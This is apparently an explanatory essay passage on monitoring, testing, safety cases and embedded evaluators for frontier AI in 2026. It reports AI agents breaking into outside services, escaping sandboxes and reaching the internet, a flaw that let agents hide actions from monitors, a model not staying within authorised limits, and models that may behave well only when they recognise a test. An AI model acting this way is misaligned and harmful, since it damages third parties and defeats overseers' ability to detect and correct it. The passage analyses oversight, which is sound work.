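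OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system's first stage as a set of detectors that examine the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first suspicion. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

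This is a stop condition written in advance, and under it uncertainty is a reason to stop. Few of the arrangements for aircraft or AI in hospitals were as clear.

The stages are necessary because serious misbehaviour is rare. For the million tasks with 100 bad ones, a detector that catches 90% of the bad tasks and wrongly flags one good task in 1,000 would raise about 1,090 alarms, of which only 90, or 8%, would be real. If the investigators then dismissed 99% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones, staff would receive about 91 alerts, of which 81 would be real. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

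Monitoring, like ultrasonic inspection, can find problems only in the places it covers. Before July, OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every run that used tools. In October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

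Detection also depends on the model being monitored. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. A change in training could therefore make the monitors less effective even if the monitors themselves don't change. OpenAI says it measures this during training and before deployment.

### Tests that a model can recognise

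Unlike a crack, a model may behave differently when it is being inspected, because some models can recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic makes no guarantees about a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the main limits on what outsiders can learn from testing a finished model.

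Researchers often measure test recognition by counting how often a model writes in its reasoning that it is probably being tested. The rates vary widely across models and kinds of test. They are best read as minimums, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it. If it does, the calculations above are far too optimistic. Suppose the agent that misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Its rate of misbehaviour in testing falls to one in 100,000, and the chance that 30,000 test tasks will reveal it falls from 95% to 26%. If it recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, more testing won't help, just as ten inspections of a pump shaft from the wrong end didn't help.

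This is another reason to sample a model's real work. A large difference between its behaviour in tests and in service would show that the tests had been misleading. A match would be reassuring about common behaviour, but the sample may still miss behaviour that is rare and serious.

### How the problems of 2026 came to light

The July breach affected Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out.

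OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from doing research work that could run programs or reach the internet, and reviewed each workload before letting it resume. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training through rewards for a model's actions) for the models it was preparing to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it tried smaller ones and gathered more evidence that the models behaved as intended. The largest run resumed on 28 August. Meanwhile, OpenAI had found that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety framework.

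The September incident led to a longer list of repairs. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and set teams of agents to attack its own defences. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said the agents had found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut the training environment off from the internet, and resumed training on 1 October after 11 days.

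| Problem | What revealed it | What OpenAI did before going on |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face (July) | An outside party, the victim | Isolated the work more strongly, extended monitoring and checked each paused workload |
| Astra might have reached the Critical level (August) | OpenAI's own assessment | Applied its strictest security and kept many workloads paused until they met it |
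| A model in training reached the internet (September) | Continuous monitoring | Attacked its own defences, fixed the flaws and took training offline |
| GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised limits (September) | Tests before release | Shelved the planned October release |
| Agents could have hidden actions from the monitors (October) | An outside review | Patched the weaknesses, though METR and Redwood had not verified this |

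The public record shows no case in which a periodic test by OpenAI found any of these. Testing did work for GPT-6.1 Astra, where the behaviour was apparently common enough to appear in a trial and the company was willing to give up the release. The pauses applied to training and internal use, so they show that a developer will interrupt its research, but not what would make it withdraw a product from customers.

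Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's Claude models escaped from cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off and got into the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic disclosed this at the end of July, although the tests went back to April. It halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its policy did not require that pause or set a condition for ending it.

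OpenAI's attack on its own defences was a kind of proof test and, like the F-111's, it is more convincing because it produced failures. The Tribune also quotes OpenAI as saying that it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from the monitors. But the test may have been too weak, because the attackers were the strongest models OpenAI already had, and training is meant to produce a stronger one. Working in teams with a lot of computing power gave the attackers some margin, but nobody knows how much. OpenAI says it now runs such attacks continuously, which is sensible because the margin shrinks as the model in training improves.

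OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which explains the new defences, on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed. The public therefore had to judge the restart after it had happened.

### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

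Even a modest document could have been useful before July. Writing it would have meant naming monitoring as one of the protections and listing the runs it covered. That list would have made it obvious that some runs had tools but no monitoring.

Periodic inspection also suits a training run better than a finished model, because training continually changes the weights. Testers can examine a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. The case could then allow a stated amount of further training, as a justified period does for a graphite core. To set that amount, the company would need evidence that dangerous behaviour develops slowly enough between checkpoints, and OpenAI's remark about new complexity is a reason to doubt that it does. Until someone has measured how quickly such behaviour can appear, keeping checkpoints close together is a precaution with no calculated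 margin, and containment has to protect everyone.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The group's review should be compulsory, because stopping a training run delays the company's most valuable product and whoever writes the safety case works for the company. Permission should expire if the reviewers have not reached a decision.

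### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research argues that outsiders who test only the finished model test it too late. The July breach happened earlier in development, so no test of a final version could have caught it. The risk also depends on procedures that outsiders can't see, such as whether monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo wants "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a developer with the same access as its employees. Apollo has an interest in this because it is trying to become one, but the record of 2026 supports its argument.

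In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six evaluators have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They generally can't see a few things, including customer data, legal advice and the design of the models. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only material in categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

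Other evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone in the top one. In the lowest tier, an evaluator such as the biosafety group SecureBio does a narrow review and needs Anthropic's permission to publish it. A judge should therefore ask which kind of evaluator produced a favourable report, and whether that evaluator could have published an unfavourable one.

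Evaluators' financial ties to the laboratory are a further difficulty. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work, and the two companies also run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they have other significant business. They are right, because even a firm as large as Accenture has a reason to keep a valuable partner happy. Anthropic's own criteria also call for evaluators who do not depend financially on the company they assess.

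On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the assessors are well chosen but the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. OpenAI presents the arrangement as fulfilling a different promise, the voluntary White House accord of September, in which several AI companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz accepts that this first phase may be a step towards Altman's stronger pledge.

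Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner reports to an authority that can order the bank to change its practices. METR can tell the public that a model is dangerous, but Anthropic would still decide whether to keep it running.
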